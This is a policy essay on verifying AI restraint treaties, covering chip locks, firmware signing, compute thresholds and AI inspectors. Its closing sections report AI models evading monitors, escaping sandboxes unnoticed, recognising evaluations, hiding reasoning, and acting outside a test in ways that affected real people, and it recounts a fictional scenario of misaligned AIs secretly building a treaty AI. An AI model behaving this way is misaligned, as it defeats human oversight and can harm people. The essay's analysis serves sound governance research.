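A government that owns locked chips can study them in its own laboratories for as long as it likes. Shavit accepts that an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's attestation and firmware checks. Petrie and Aarne report that researchers sometimes find serious flaws in the protected areas of commercial processors, and that an older IBM security device was broken. In 2025 Nvidia did not claim that its protections would withstand sophisticated physical tampering.

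The designers answer that a cheater would have to tamper with thousands of chips without leaving visible damage on any that inspectors later pick to examine. Seals, cameras and surprise visits make this harder, even if each can fail. Ansari therefore recommends the standard that inspectors apply to nuclear material, which requires tampering to leave evidence but doesn't require it to be impossible.

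Evidence of tampering deters a government that wants to keep its violation secret, but it does much less against one that is willing to expel the inspectors and open its chips. Only an enclosure that destroys the chip before anyone can bypass the rules could stop that government. Petrie and Aarne found four security devices on sale with the top rating under the relevant American standard. Nobody has publicly broken them, but it is unclear whether they would withstand an attack by a state. AI chips also produce much more heat than these devices.

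Such an enclosure also has to avoid destroying chips by mistake. If one enclosure in a thousand failed this way each year, a data centre with 100,000 chips would lose 100 of them annually, and its owner would want less sensitive enclosures. A method that defeats one enclosure may also defeat every other of the same design. A government could practise on a few chips for years and open the rest only when it was ready to leave the agreement.

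### Who signs the updates?

A government with the right signing key could sign firmware that leaves out the rules, and its chips would run that firmware without any physical tampering. Manufacturers, most of them American, hold these keys today. China would have little reason to accept such controls, because the United States could order an American company to remove them from American chips, or could use them to switch off Chinese chips.

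Sharing control would make this harder. Suppose nine governments each hold a key, and each has a 1 percent chance of having it stolen in a given year. If any one key were enough to approve an update, a thief would have an 8.6 percent chance per year of being able to do so. If an update needed six of the nine keys and the thefts were independent, that chance would be less than one in ten billion.

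But any four governments could then block an update. If chips stop working unless they are updated every three months, those four could shut down AI computing worldwide by withholding their signatures. Petrie and colleagues suggest that some workloads could be permanently exempt, which would protect hospitals, for example, from a diplomatic dispute. But later rules could not restrict an exempt workload, even if it turned out to be dangerous.

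The signers would also have to trust the hardware. Petrie and Aarne propose publishing the guarantee processor's design and comparing it with scans of randomly chosen chips. They also suggest putting three processors from different manufacturers in each device and following the majority, so that one manufacturer could not secretly change the outcome.

### Can the cryptography last?

Nine keys give much less protection if they all depend on the same mathematics, because one flaw could let an attacker forge all nine signatures without stealing a key. Flaws can come to light suddenly, as one did in HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, which could break most of the signature schemes in use today. HAWK was a candidate for an American standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

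Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the Claude Mythos Preview model found a better attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. One researcher, who was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, gave it occasional guidance. The model discovered a symmetry in the lattice, the mathematical structure behind HAWK's keys, that nobody had exploited before. The attack cuts the effective key size in half, so users would need keys twice as long for the same security. Breaking the smallest version should have taken about 2⁶⁴ units of work but takes about 2³⁸, or roughly 67 million times less.

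HAWK's designers withdrew it from the competition. Wetmore (2026), in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, found this encouraging because the review was meant to find such flaws. Nobody was using HAWK to protect real systems, its larger keys remain impractical to break, and the attack does not affect the other candidates. The attack shows that two years of expert review can miss a weakness that an AI system finds in less than three days of work, though it does not show that a well-designed chip lock would fail. Anthropic adds that a year earlier its models could not break even the simplest ciphers, and warns against assuming that progress will stop. The same models can help designers find flaws before they build a scheme into millions of chips, but a chip already in use has to withstand attackers who keep improving.

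Cryptography that can't be updated would be a poor choice for a permanent regime. Ansari describes the embedded off-switch design as using circuits on the chip to check each licence with the ECDSA signature scheme and public keys stored in memory that nobody can rewrite. A sufficiently large quantum computer could break ECDSA. Petrie and Aarne would prefer signatures that resist quantum computers, but the HAWK signature scheme was supposed to do that.

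If the cryptography is replaceable, the signers can install a new scheme when the old one weakens, but they must do so before anyone can forge the old signatures. A chip can check only the kinds of signature it already supports, so the update that installs the new scheme must be signed with the old one. A government that can forge the old signatures can install its own update on its chips first, and the genuine update will then have no effect. Requiring two signatures based on unrelated mathematics would help, because if one scheme were broken, the other would still protect the chips while the signers replaced the broken one.

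Anyone who can replace the cryptography through this update channel may also be able to replace the rules. Petrie and Aarne note that an update could even change the conditions for accepting later updates. In the example with nine keys, six governments could approve an update that let a single key authorize all later ones, and whoever held that key would control every chip that installed it. Engineers could prevent this by building the rules permanently into the silicon, but then correcting a mistake or tightening a limit would require replacing the chips.

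A regime that changed its signature scheme every 20 years would change it 50 times in a thousand years. If each change had a 1 percent chance of going badly wrong, the regime would have about a 60 percent chance of making all 50 without a serious failure.

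## Would limits on computing power survive better algorithms?

Even if nobody ever broke the hardware locks, they would control only how much computing power goes into training. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, through better model designs, training methods and data. Because of this algorithmic progress, a fixed limit that rules out a dangerous model this year may permit an equally dangerous one in three years.

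### How fast the requirement falls

Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, go out of date quickly because the best models soon get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F in this way:

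C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b is the quality of the training recipe, meaning its algorithms and data. Estimating k required models of different sizes that shared a recipe. Three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, met this requirement and gave an average k of 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A year of better recipes therefore improved models as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

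The result depends heavily on k. If extra compute helps only a little, better recipes must explain more of the improvement. The first two Llama generations give gains of about fivefold and fourfold a year, but the third gives twentyfold. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the last figure but had no strong reason to leave it out. Their full range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50. When they followed the models with the best recipes instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to 9.

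Other estimates of algorithmic progress vary just as widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold a year. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates from threefold to 60-fold.

In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train (Kaplan, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish warned in a post that a threshold of 10²⁶ could miss capable models (reported in IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). Anthropic had called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported a Californian AI law, but since June it has recommended 10²⁵. The Intelsat-style plan, with its limit of 10²⁷, would have let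 members train most of these models without asking permission.

The disclosure does not cover every model. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more compute, and that the amount that matters for an agreement is the amount the dangerous capabilities need.

### From thousands of chips to one

If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁶/6⁵, or about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, in five years. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, around 40 percent of an H100's rated speed, performs about 1.26 × 10²² FLOP in a year. The training run would therefore shrink from roughly 8,000 chip-years to about one.

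The table's last column shows the time until 16 H100s, the most that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unmonitored, could complete the run within a year.

| Efficiency gain per year | FLOP needed after five years | Chip-years | Within reach of 16 chips after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | 250 | 9.0 years |
| 3-fold | 4.1 × 10²³ | 33 | 5.6 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 × 10²² | 1 | 3.5 years |
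| 9-fold | 1.7 × 10²¹ | 0.13 | 2.8 years |

Faster chips would bring all these dates forward. A large error in the rate moves them by only a few years, because the requirement falls exponentially.

### Would progress slow down under a limit?

The table applies a rate measured on large models to runs thousands of times smaller, which assumes that efficiency improves equally fast at every scale. Ho and colleagues made the same assumption because they didn't have enough data to test it.

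There is some evidence that better algorithms would not defeat limits on computing power. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started from an earlier estimate that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they tested the main improvements on small models, they could account for less than a tenfold gain. Most of the rest seems to come from improvements whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. The biggest was the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older one called the LSTM. In their experiments, it was about 8 times as efficient at reaching an easy target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. They extrapolate that it would be about 350 times as efficient for runs of the size common in 2023. For runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the improvements of the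 period together may have raised efficiency by only a factor of 20.

If this is right, small hidden projects would gain less from new methods than the table implies. Gundlach and colleagues also expect limits on compute to slow the discovery of new methods, since researchers without large computers could not tell which ones would prove useful. But their largest model had only 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and they tested nothing invented after 2023.

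*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute behind the papers that introduced 36 improvements used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. A cap of eight H100s per developer would still have allowed about half of the improvements. All the experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which the chip in the table could do in 28 hours. These figures leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, but researchers working under a cap would learn to use less compute. The requirements were also growing, and if Barnett's trend continued, the median improvement in 2028 would need around 1,000 H100s.

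The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Inventing the Transformer took little computing power, but most of its value appeared only when companies trained much bigger models. Under a cap, researchers might therefore still have plenty of new ideas but struggle to tell which ones matter. The exclusive developer could find out because it would have the largest computers, and a hidden project would benefit if the findings leaked.

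Algorithms can't improve forever, but they may improve enough to make limits on computing power ineffective. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes that efficiency can improve at most 100,000-fold from its 2025 level, and describes this number as highly speculative. At that ceiling, a training run that took 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 would take 10²¹, or about a month on one chip. *GATE* also cites an estimate that a human brain performs around 10²⁴ FLOP in its first 30 years, which is about 80 years of work for one chip. This estimate leaves out whatever evolution had already built into the brain. A small hidden site could perform either amount of computation.

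An average can also hide large differences between capabilities. Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models did better at coding than expected from their overall scores, and worse on a test that used images. A few abilities, such as doing AI research without help, would matter most to a restraint regime, and the compute needed for those could fall faster or slower than the average.

Some methods add capability with little or no extra training. Ansari lists letting a model reason for longer, and fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1 percent of the original training compute. Developers can also train a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate. If an exclusive developer offered its models to the public, outsiders could distil them.

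### If AI does the research

Forethought argues that AI systems able to fully automate AI development might produce dramatically better successors within months, even if computing power stayed fixed. Limits on how many experiments they could run at once and training runs that take months would slow this progress, but Forethought thinks the systems could find ways around both obstacles.

The findings about scale count against this, because methods that help only on larger computers would do less for researchers whose computers stay the same. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the objection but thinks the effect is small. In his invented example, a company appears to have made its training three times as efficient in a year, and the gain is still 2.5 times when it compares the old and new recipes at the old scale. He guesses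 that companies compare models only a few months apart, during which their computers don't grow much, and asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

Until then, outsiders have little evidence. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the outside evaluator METR tried to find out how much AI speeds up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it might have helped competitors.

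Automated research needs a trained model and enough chips to run it, and a ban on large training runs restricts neither. If governments impose limits only after a model that can do this research exists, they'll have to control how people run models as well as how they train them.

### Many small sites instead of one large one

A violator could spread training across several small sites before algorithms improve enough to make one small site enough. In ordinary training, thousands of chips constantly exchange results, so they have to sit close together on fast connections. With newer low-communication methods, groups of chips work separately and exchange results only occasionally, over ordinary internet links.

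*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes training across several data centres from training that pools many small machines. Inspectors who monitor large data centres can still find the first kind. Pooled training is harder to stop because it has no off-switch. It is unclear how closely these methods can match training in one place.

Better algorithms make it easier to evade limits by splitting work among small groups of chips. Work that takes 8,000 chip-years today would need about 500 groups of 16 chips running for a year, and somebody would probably notice that many groups working together. If algorithms became six times as efficient each year, about 14 groups would be enough after two years.

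Barnett's *The Closing Window* suggests limiting the memory in unmonitored groups, shrinking the permitted groups, or asking internet providers to look for the traffic that pooled training produces. A competent violator might disguise the traffic, and intelligence agencies would then have to find the project by other means.

### Lowering the threshold

The simplest response is to lower the limit as training becomes more efficient. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that a panel of experts revise it regularly, and notes that the European Commission can already update the compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act without a full vote of the Parliament. If training became six times more efficient each year, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to about 1.3 × 10²⁰ in five years. One chip can do that much computation in less than four days, and a limit that low would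 outlaw a great deal of harmless science.

The surveillance required grows just as quickly. The world's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips could form at most 2,500 groups of 8,000, and inspectors could plausibly visit every group. The same chips could form 1.25 million groups of 16. If one chip were enough, inspectors would have to account for all 20 million, and Barnett thinks control through compute would probably become infeasible once a single consumer graphics card was sufficient. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that monitoring must either keep expanding or cover a large share of the world's chips from the start.

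### Measuring capability instead

A limit on what models can do would not go out of date when training required less computing power. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

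Kaplan is keen to work on shared measures but thinks pretraining loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One is that it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve science problems, so a developer could make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. Testing abilities directly has problems too, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

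Testing also comes late, because inspectors can test only a model that at least partly exists, and by then somebody may have copied its weights. Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem. Inspectors could test at intervals during training, which would suit an exclusive developer that lets them in.

This kind of limit requires close surveillance of a few known laboratories and almost none of anyone else, so it doesn't detect hidden projects. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes using compute as an initial filter to decide which models need closer evaluation. That is sensible for models that developers declare, but a dangerous model trained with too little compute to trigger the filter would not get that evaluation.

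### Restricting research and publication

Governments could try to slow algorithmic progress itself. Barnett believes they would need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months. He suggests keeping track of the relevant researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work. The top companies employ about 5,000 of them, far fewer than the number of small groups of chips that could exist. But the surveillance would be more personal, and it would have to follow researchers when they changed jobs or moved abroad. Rival governments would also want to look inside each other's classified programmes. If AI systems could do the research, watching the humans would achieve much less.

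Someone would also have to decide which research to forbid. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose a definition for companies that agree to spend less compute on improving their models. They would rather restrict some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI, and they treat activities that use little compute as negligible. Exempting those activities is reasonable for temporarily slowing a large company, but it would leave a serious gap in a permanent regime. A quarter of the improvements in Barnett's catalogue took a negligible number of FLOP, though some of them needed many chips for brief tests.

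Limits on research compute are easier to check than limits on ideas. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose capping the share of a company's compute that it may use for capabilities research. They estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think this most likely would not be enough, and would use the year to set up something more durable.

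Controlling publication would let researchers keep working but stop them from making their results public. Leading companies and smaller groups currently publish methods for training AI across scattered sites. Secrecy would slow the spread of such methods, but a researcher can carry an idea out of a laboratory in their head, and someone else may think of it independently. Officials would have to watch journals, code-sharing sites and private messages, and so monitor many more people than the researchers themselves.

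Plan A would publish new algorithms, on the theory that inspectors would monitor every group of chips large enough to use them. backslashN worries that Anthropic's disclosure undermines that theory, and another commenter concludes that Plan A's pause could not last as long as its designers hoped. Openness would let more people check whether the permitted work was safe, but it would also give hidden projects the latest methods.

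### Using the lead for defence

The exclusive developer could also accept that others will eventually catch up, and use the time before they do to prepare defences. Suppose it trains with 10²⁶ FLOP and every new method leaks at once. At sixfold annual progress, an unmonitored group of 16 chips would always be about three and a half years behind. At ninefold progress, the lead would shrink to 2.8 years. Training with 10²⁸ FLOP would add about two and a half years at the sixfold rate, but the developer would have to build much more powerful systems, which is dangerous if nobody yet knows how to control them.

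If the defences worked against anything a small group could build, governments could leave small groups alone, which would require less surveillance than any other response. If the only working defence was to find and stop hidden projects, the lead would mainly supply better tools for watching everybody.

### How much time the limits buy

A fixed compute threshold lowers the hazard at first, but the hazard then rises as better algorithms let more people train a dangerous model without being noticed. Tightening the limit adds little time. If algorithms became six times more efficient each year, cutting the permitted group from 16 chips to one would gain about a year and a half, while multiplying the number of places to watch by 16. Slowing algorithmic progress would add much more. If restrictions on research cut the rate from sixfold to twofold a year, 16 chips would be enough to train a dangerous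 model after nine years instead of three and a half. At 1.3-fold a year, it would take about 24 years.

Those years could be decisive for states that only want to hold out until AI is safe. If safe methods have the illustrative 3 percent chance of arriving each year, the chance of having them is about 10 percent within three and a half years, 24 percent within nine years and 52 percent within 24 years. The gain would be smaller if the restrictions also slowed safety research.

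Limits on compute could lower the hazard permanently only if efficiency stopped improving while dangerous training was still too big to hide, or if governments suppressed the relevant research almost perfectly and forever. The rough ceilings in *GATE* suggest that efficiency is unlikely to stop improving that early. Suppression gets harder with every leak, because nobody can take back a method that has spread, whereas hidden chips eventually wear out. On present evidence, compute limits can reduce the danger for some years, and perhaps for a few decades if governments also slow research, but a permanent regime would need another way to keep the hazard falling.

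## Could AI systems monitor and enforce compliance?

As dangerous training runs get smaller, inspectors have to examine more sites, code and researchers. No inspectorate could hire enough people to read all the resulting material, but AI systems could. How much governments would have to trust these systems depends on what the systems are allowed to do when they find a possible violation.

### Four levels of authority

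An AI system that only sorts evidence has the least power. It reads experiment logs and records of chip sales and electricity use, then ranks whatever looks suspicious, and human inspectors decide what to follow up. If it makes a mistake, an inspector wastes some time or misses something that a person might have missed anyway.

A sealed AI inspector examines secrets that no foreign official may see, such as a rival's training code, and releases only a verdict on compliance. People still decide how to respond, but they cannot see the evidence behind the verdict.

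An automatic enforcer acts on its findings by applying penalties that governments have fixed in advance, such as cancelling the licences of a suspect's chips.

A treaty AI would also interpret the agreement. Drafters cannot foresee every new way of training a model, so the AI would have to rule on whether an unforeseen method breaks the rules, and then enforce its ruling.

The International Atomic Energy Agency checks compliance and refers apparent violations to states, mainly through the UN Security Council, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). Its inspectors have no power to punish. Locked chips already both verify and enforce a rule. An automatic enforcer would do something similar for rules that a chip cannot check by itself, such as a ban on certain kinds of research.

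### From the AI Nanny to the treaty AI

The earliest proposals for AI enforcement were also the most ambitious. In a 2011 essay, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested building an "AI Nanny", a "powerful yet limited" general AI that would keep the planet under control while people worked out how to create something more capable. His 2012 paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, described a Nanny with mildly superhuman intelligence and surveillance powers. It could prevent the Singularity (runaway growth in machine intelligence) forever, or delay it until people understood how to make it go well.

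The reference page *Nanny AI* lists some of the design's features. The Nanny would block any technology that might hinder it, reinterpret its goals when people asked, and yield control to another AI at a fixed time. Blocking rival technology would entrench its control. The handover is meant to end that control, but by then nobody else would have the power to enforce it.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) classifies AI systems by how much they do without instructions. An oracle answers questions, a genie carries out a command and waits for the next one, and a sovereign pursues broad goals on its own. A sealed inspector is an oracle that can say very little, while a treaty AI is a sovereign. Bostrom thought people could confine an oracle more thoroughly than a genie or a sovereign, because it affects the world only through its answers.

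In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in 2025, the leading American and Chinese AI systems design a joint successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to uphold a peace treaty. Both governments accept it, but the two systems are misaligned and have built it to serve their own goals. A reader's comment on a later scenario, *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, describes a different AI also named Consensus-1, which rules the Earth, limits how much of space each rival AI may use, and punishes violators with robotic police.

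These scenarios are speculative fiction and are not evidence of how likely such an outcome is, but *AI 2027* identifies a real difficulty. Governments that cannot check a treaty AI's design themselves will ask their own AI systems to do it, and the treaty AI will then be only as trustworthy as those systems.

### What researchers propose now

Recent proposals give AI much less authority. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check that nobody is doing forbidden research. One is to have an AI system review all the code, experiment logs and research documents at organisations likely to break the rules. The system would report only findings that bear on compliance, such as a new training method in a program. Resident human auditors, interviews and rewards for whistleblowers would supplement this review.

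Companies already use AI to look for bugs and security flaws in code, and Scher thinks they could adapt some of these tools. The harder part is making sure the review happens every time it should, and that the reviewing AI is skilled, resists manipulation and is not trying to sabotage the process.

By the time governments sign an agreement, AI systems may be doing most AI research. These systems are easy to copy and hard to find, which helps cheaters, but Scher notes that monitoring them closely raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also suggests designing AI systems to refuse to help anyone violate an international agreement. Cheaters would then need a model without that restriction.

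### One inspection, step by step

The sealed inspector is the most interesting of these ideas for a treaty, because rivals could use it to check each other without exposing their secrets. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) describes how one could work. In one example, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores personal data unsafely. The regulator and the company agree on an AI model and a question. The model then reads the company's code on a sealed computer and can answer only YES or NO.

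Cryptography can already answer simple questions about secret data, but it is far too slow for this kind of reading. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) cites a test in which a model with seven billion parameters took about five minutes to produce each token, roughly a word or part of one. The paper's prototype runs models of seven to nine billion parameters inside protected hardware and answers in seconds.

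Suppose China suspects that an American data centre has carried out a forbidden training run, and the United States refuses to show its code to Chinese officials.

The two governments first have to agree on a model, an exact question and a list of permitted answers. Both will want to examine the model's weights, but Shumailov and colleagues warn that anyone who has the weights can search in private for inputs that fool the model. Governments could choose a model today, but they could not prove that it has no hidden loyalty to one side, because methods for studying models' inner workings do not yet give conclusive evidence that all experts would accept, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

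The model also has to judge compliance accurately. When Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2024, to check solutions to a colouring puzzle, it was right only 35 percent of the time. Current models are much stronger, but governments would still have to test any model they used on realistic evidence.

Next, both sides need to know that the sealed computer is running the agreed model. The computer can attest to this by signing a fingerprint of the model's weights. This already works in the prototype, where fingerprinting a model took about a minute and signing the inputs and answers added less than 0.2 percent to the running time. However, Duddu and He leave out attacks that infer secrets from a chip's physical behaviour, and they assume that everybody trusts the hardware manufacturers, Intel and Nvidia. China has little reason to trust two American companies.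 Shumailov and colleagues suggest building an open model directly into hardware, which both sides would X-ray and compare with the blueprints, but only as a thought experiment.

The American operator then loads its code, logs and chip records into the sealed computer, which signs a fingerprint of everything it receives. The fingerprint proves what the model read but not that the operator handed over everything, so inspectors would have to compare the files with records that the operator could not edit, such as those kept by tamper-resistant chips. The operator might also learn what the inspector was looking for by watching which files the model opened. Duddu and He prevent this by making the model read every record in the same order whatever the question, but they concede that this would be impractical above 100,000 records, and a large AI company probably has many more.

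Limiting the model's possible answers protects the American secrets. A verdict chosen from k options can reveal at most log₂(k) bits of information, so a YES or NO reveals at most one bit. A thousand such verdicts would reveal no more than 125 characters of ordinary text. The time the model takes to answer can also leak information, so Duddu and He make every answer take equally long.

Longer answers are riskier because they can reveal sensitive details. When Duddu and He asked unprotected models hostile questions, the models disclosed such details in about half to all of their answers, depending on the model and the task. Extra training and a second model that checked each answer cut this to 5 percent or less. That rate might still be too high for nuclear or military secrets, which is a good reason to insist on one-word answers.

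But a one-word verdict is hard to act on. If it is YES, China cannot show other countries why, and the United States cannot point out an innocent explanation. A sensible treaty would make the verdict grounds for a human inspection.

Finally, the two sides erase what the model has read. Running a model does not change its weights, so the secrets remain only in the computer's memory and storage. In early 2025 Shumailov and colleagues reported that Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips could not guarantee this erasure by themselves, and that operators had to isolate the machines and switch them off and on again. Erasure also destroys the evidence that the accused would need for an appeal, but the operator could keep its own copy, and the signed fingerprint would show that a second inspection was reading the same files.

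### A thousand false alarms

Suppose AI monitors examine a million computing workloads in a year, ten of which break the rules. If the monitors catch 99 percent of violations and wrongly flag 0.1 percent of legitimate workloads, they will raise about ten true alarms and 1,000 false ones, so only about one alarm in a hundred will be real.

In general, if q is the share of workloads that break the rules, d the chance of detecting a violation and f the chance of wrongly flagging a legitimate workload, then

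share of alarms that are real = qd / (qd + (1 − q)f)

When violations are rare, the false-alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate. With 10 violations and about 1,000 false alarms, for example, raising the detection rate from 99 to 100 percent adds an average of 0.1 true alarms, while cutting the false-alarm rate by 90 percent removes about 900 false ones.

| Monitoring arrangement | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
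|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 1% of legitimate workloads | 9.9 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Flags 0.1% | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Flags 0.01% | 9.9 | 100 | 9% |
| Flags 0.001% | 9.9 | 10 | 50% |
| Two independent monitors, each flagging 0.1%, must agree | 9.8 | 1 | 91% |

A thousand false alarms are tolerable when an AI system is sorting workloads for human inspectors to check. If it cuts a million workloads to about a thousand, and each takes one inspector a week, about 20 inspectors could check them all within a year. They would need ordinary access, because MIRI's draft treaty allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country.

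If the same monitor imposed penalties automatically, it would punish about a hundred innocent operators for every guilty one, and governments would soon demand exemptions or switch it off. For 99 percent of its penalties to fall on real violators, it would have to wrongly flag no more than about one legitimate workload in ten million.

Requiring two monitors to agree would work as well as the bottom row of the table shows only if they make unrelated mistakes, and two models trained on similar data may well be fooled by the same things. Governments could also make the automatic penalty small and reversible, such as a two-day suspension while a person reviews the case. That would reduce the harm from false alarms, but a person would again be making the important decision.

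The detection rate is less certain than the false-alarm rate. Inspectors can measure false alarms on the huge number of legitimate workloads they see every day, but they can measure detection only on known violations. They would have to stage most of these themselves, and a real violator would try something they had not thought of.

### Does a trusted enforcer need the thing everyone is waiting for?

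A treaty AI would have to be very capable, since it would have to enforce the treaty against governments and perhaps their AI systems, and extremely reliable, since nobody could overrule it. Researchers who could build such a system would already have solved most of the problem that the regime was supposed to give them time to solve. A treaty AI built without that solution would be one of the dangers the regime was meant to prevent.

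This circularity objection is about as old as the AI Nanny proposal. According to *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that programming a safe Nanny would require solving most or all of the problems of programming an AI that is friendly to people in general. Goertzel acknowledged that a Nanny would bring risks of its own but thought it might be a necessary evil.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* similarly estimates that researchers could probably make current AI systems obey international agreements after a few years of work, but that doing so for future systems may be as hard as alignment in general.

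Defenders of AI monitoring can reply that most of the job doesn't need such a powerful system. A sealed inspector only has to recognise a training run in a set of files, and an existing model below the agreed limit might do that well enough. The inspector can't act on its conclusions, and it retains nothing it read once the inspection ends. Even if it had bad intentions, the worst it could do is give the wrong one-word answer.

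I/O limits of this kind answer the objection for an AI sorter, and mostly for a sealed inspector, but not for a treaty AI. A treaty AI's main task is to decide cases that the rules do not settle, so it would need to share human values as well as follow rules. Scher deliberately leaves open which research a treaty should forbid, and a system that had to decide this itself would need good judgement about what is dangerous and what is worth allowing. Even with perfect judgement, it would be governing people who had never agreed to it.

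The reply is also weaker if a cheater has better AI than the inspectors. A wrong one-word answer could hide the one project that matters, and a weak model may give that answer because a cheater with a stronger model has arranged the evidence to mislead it. How useful modest monitors would still be depends on how reliable monitoring is in practice.

### What the UK's tests found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests leading models before release, describes a common arrangement in which one frontier AI system reviews the actions and written reasoning of another (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2 December 2026). The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), finds that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected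 in May.

One such property is that models have needed to write down their reasoning to solve hard problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). The best earlier result was on problems that would take the student about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers tell them to, but they still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

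In another test, AISI told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that restricts what a program can do, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version without its usual safeguards. The monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complicated actions.

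These results weaken the case for using AI to monitor other AI systems doing research. They do less damage to the case for inspecting training runs, which use a lot of computing power and leave long records. AISI itself thinks monitoring still works where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning. A large training run is hard to hide, though a small one might not be.

The findings also make it harder to choose an inspector. Before trusting a model with the job, governments would want to know how it behaves when it thinks nobody is checking. In 96 percent of runs in one of the tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. OpenAI found that its agents wrote down much less of their reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. A model that recognises tests could pass all of them and behave differently in a real inspection. Nobody has shown that a current model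 would do this to deceive treaty inspectors, but governments would find it difficult to rule out.

An inspector with tools and network access would need even more careful limits. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a test in which AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. AISI had left internet access on, as it routinely did at the time, and the model's cybersecurity safeguards were off. A model that could only read files and answer YES or NO could not have taken those actions.

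Outsiders know little about how well AI companies' own AI monitors work. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) report that these monitors are now the main oversight of the AI agents that developers use internally, and that developers often build them from their own models. monika_j and Hobbhahn want independent evaluators inside the companies to test whether the monitors cover every use, would detect a rogue agent and deserve trust. An exclusive developer that supplied its own monitors would need the same outside checks, but the evaluators could not use a competitor's models instead.

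### When inspectors learn from each other

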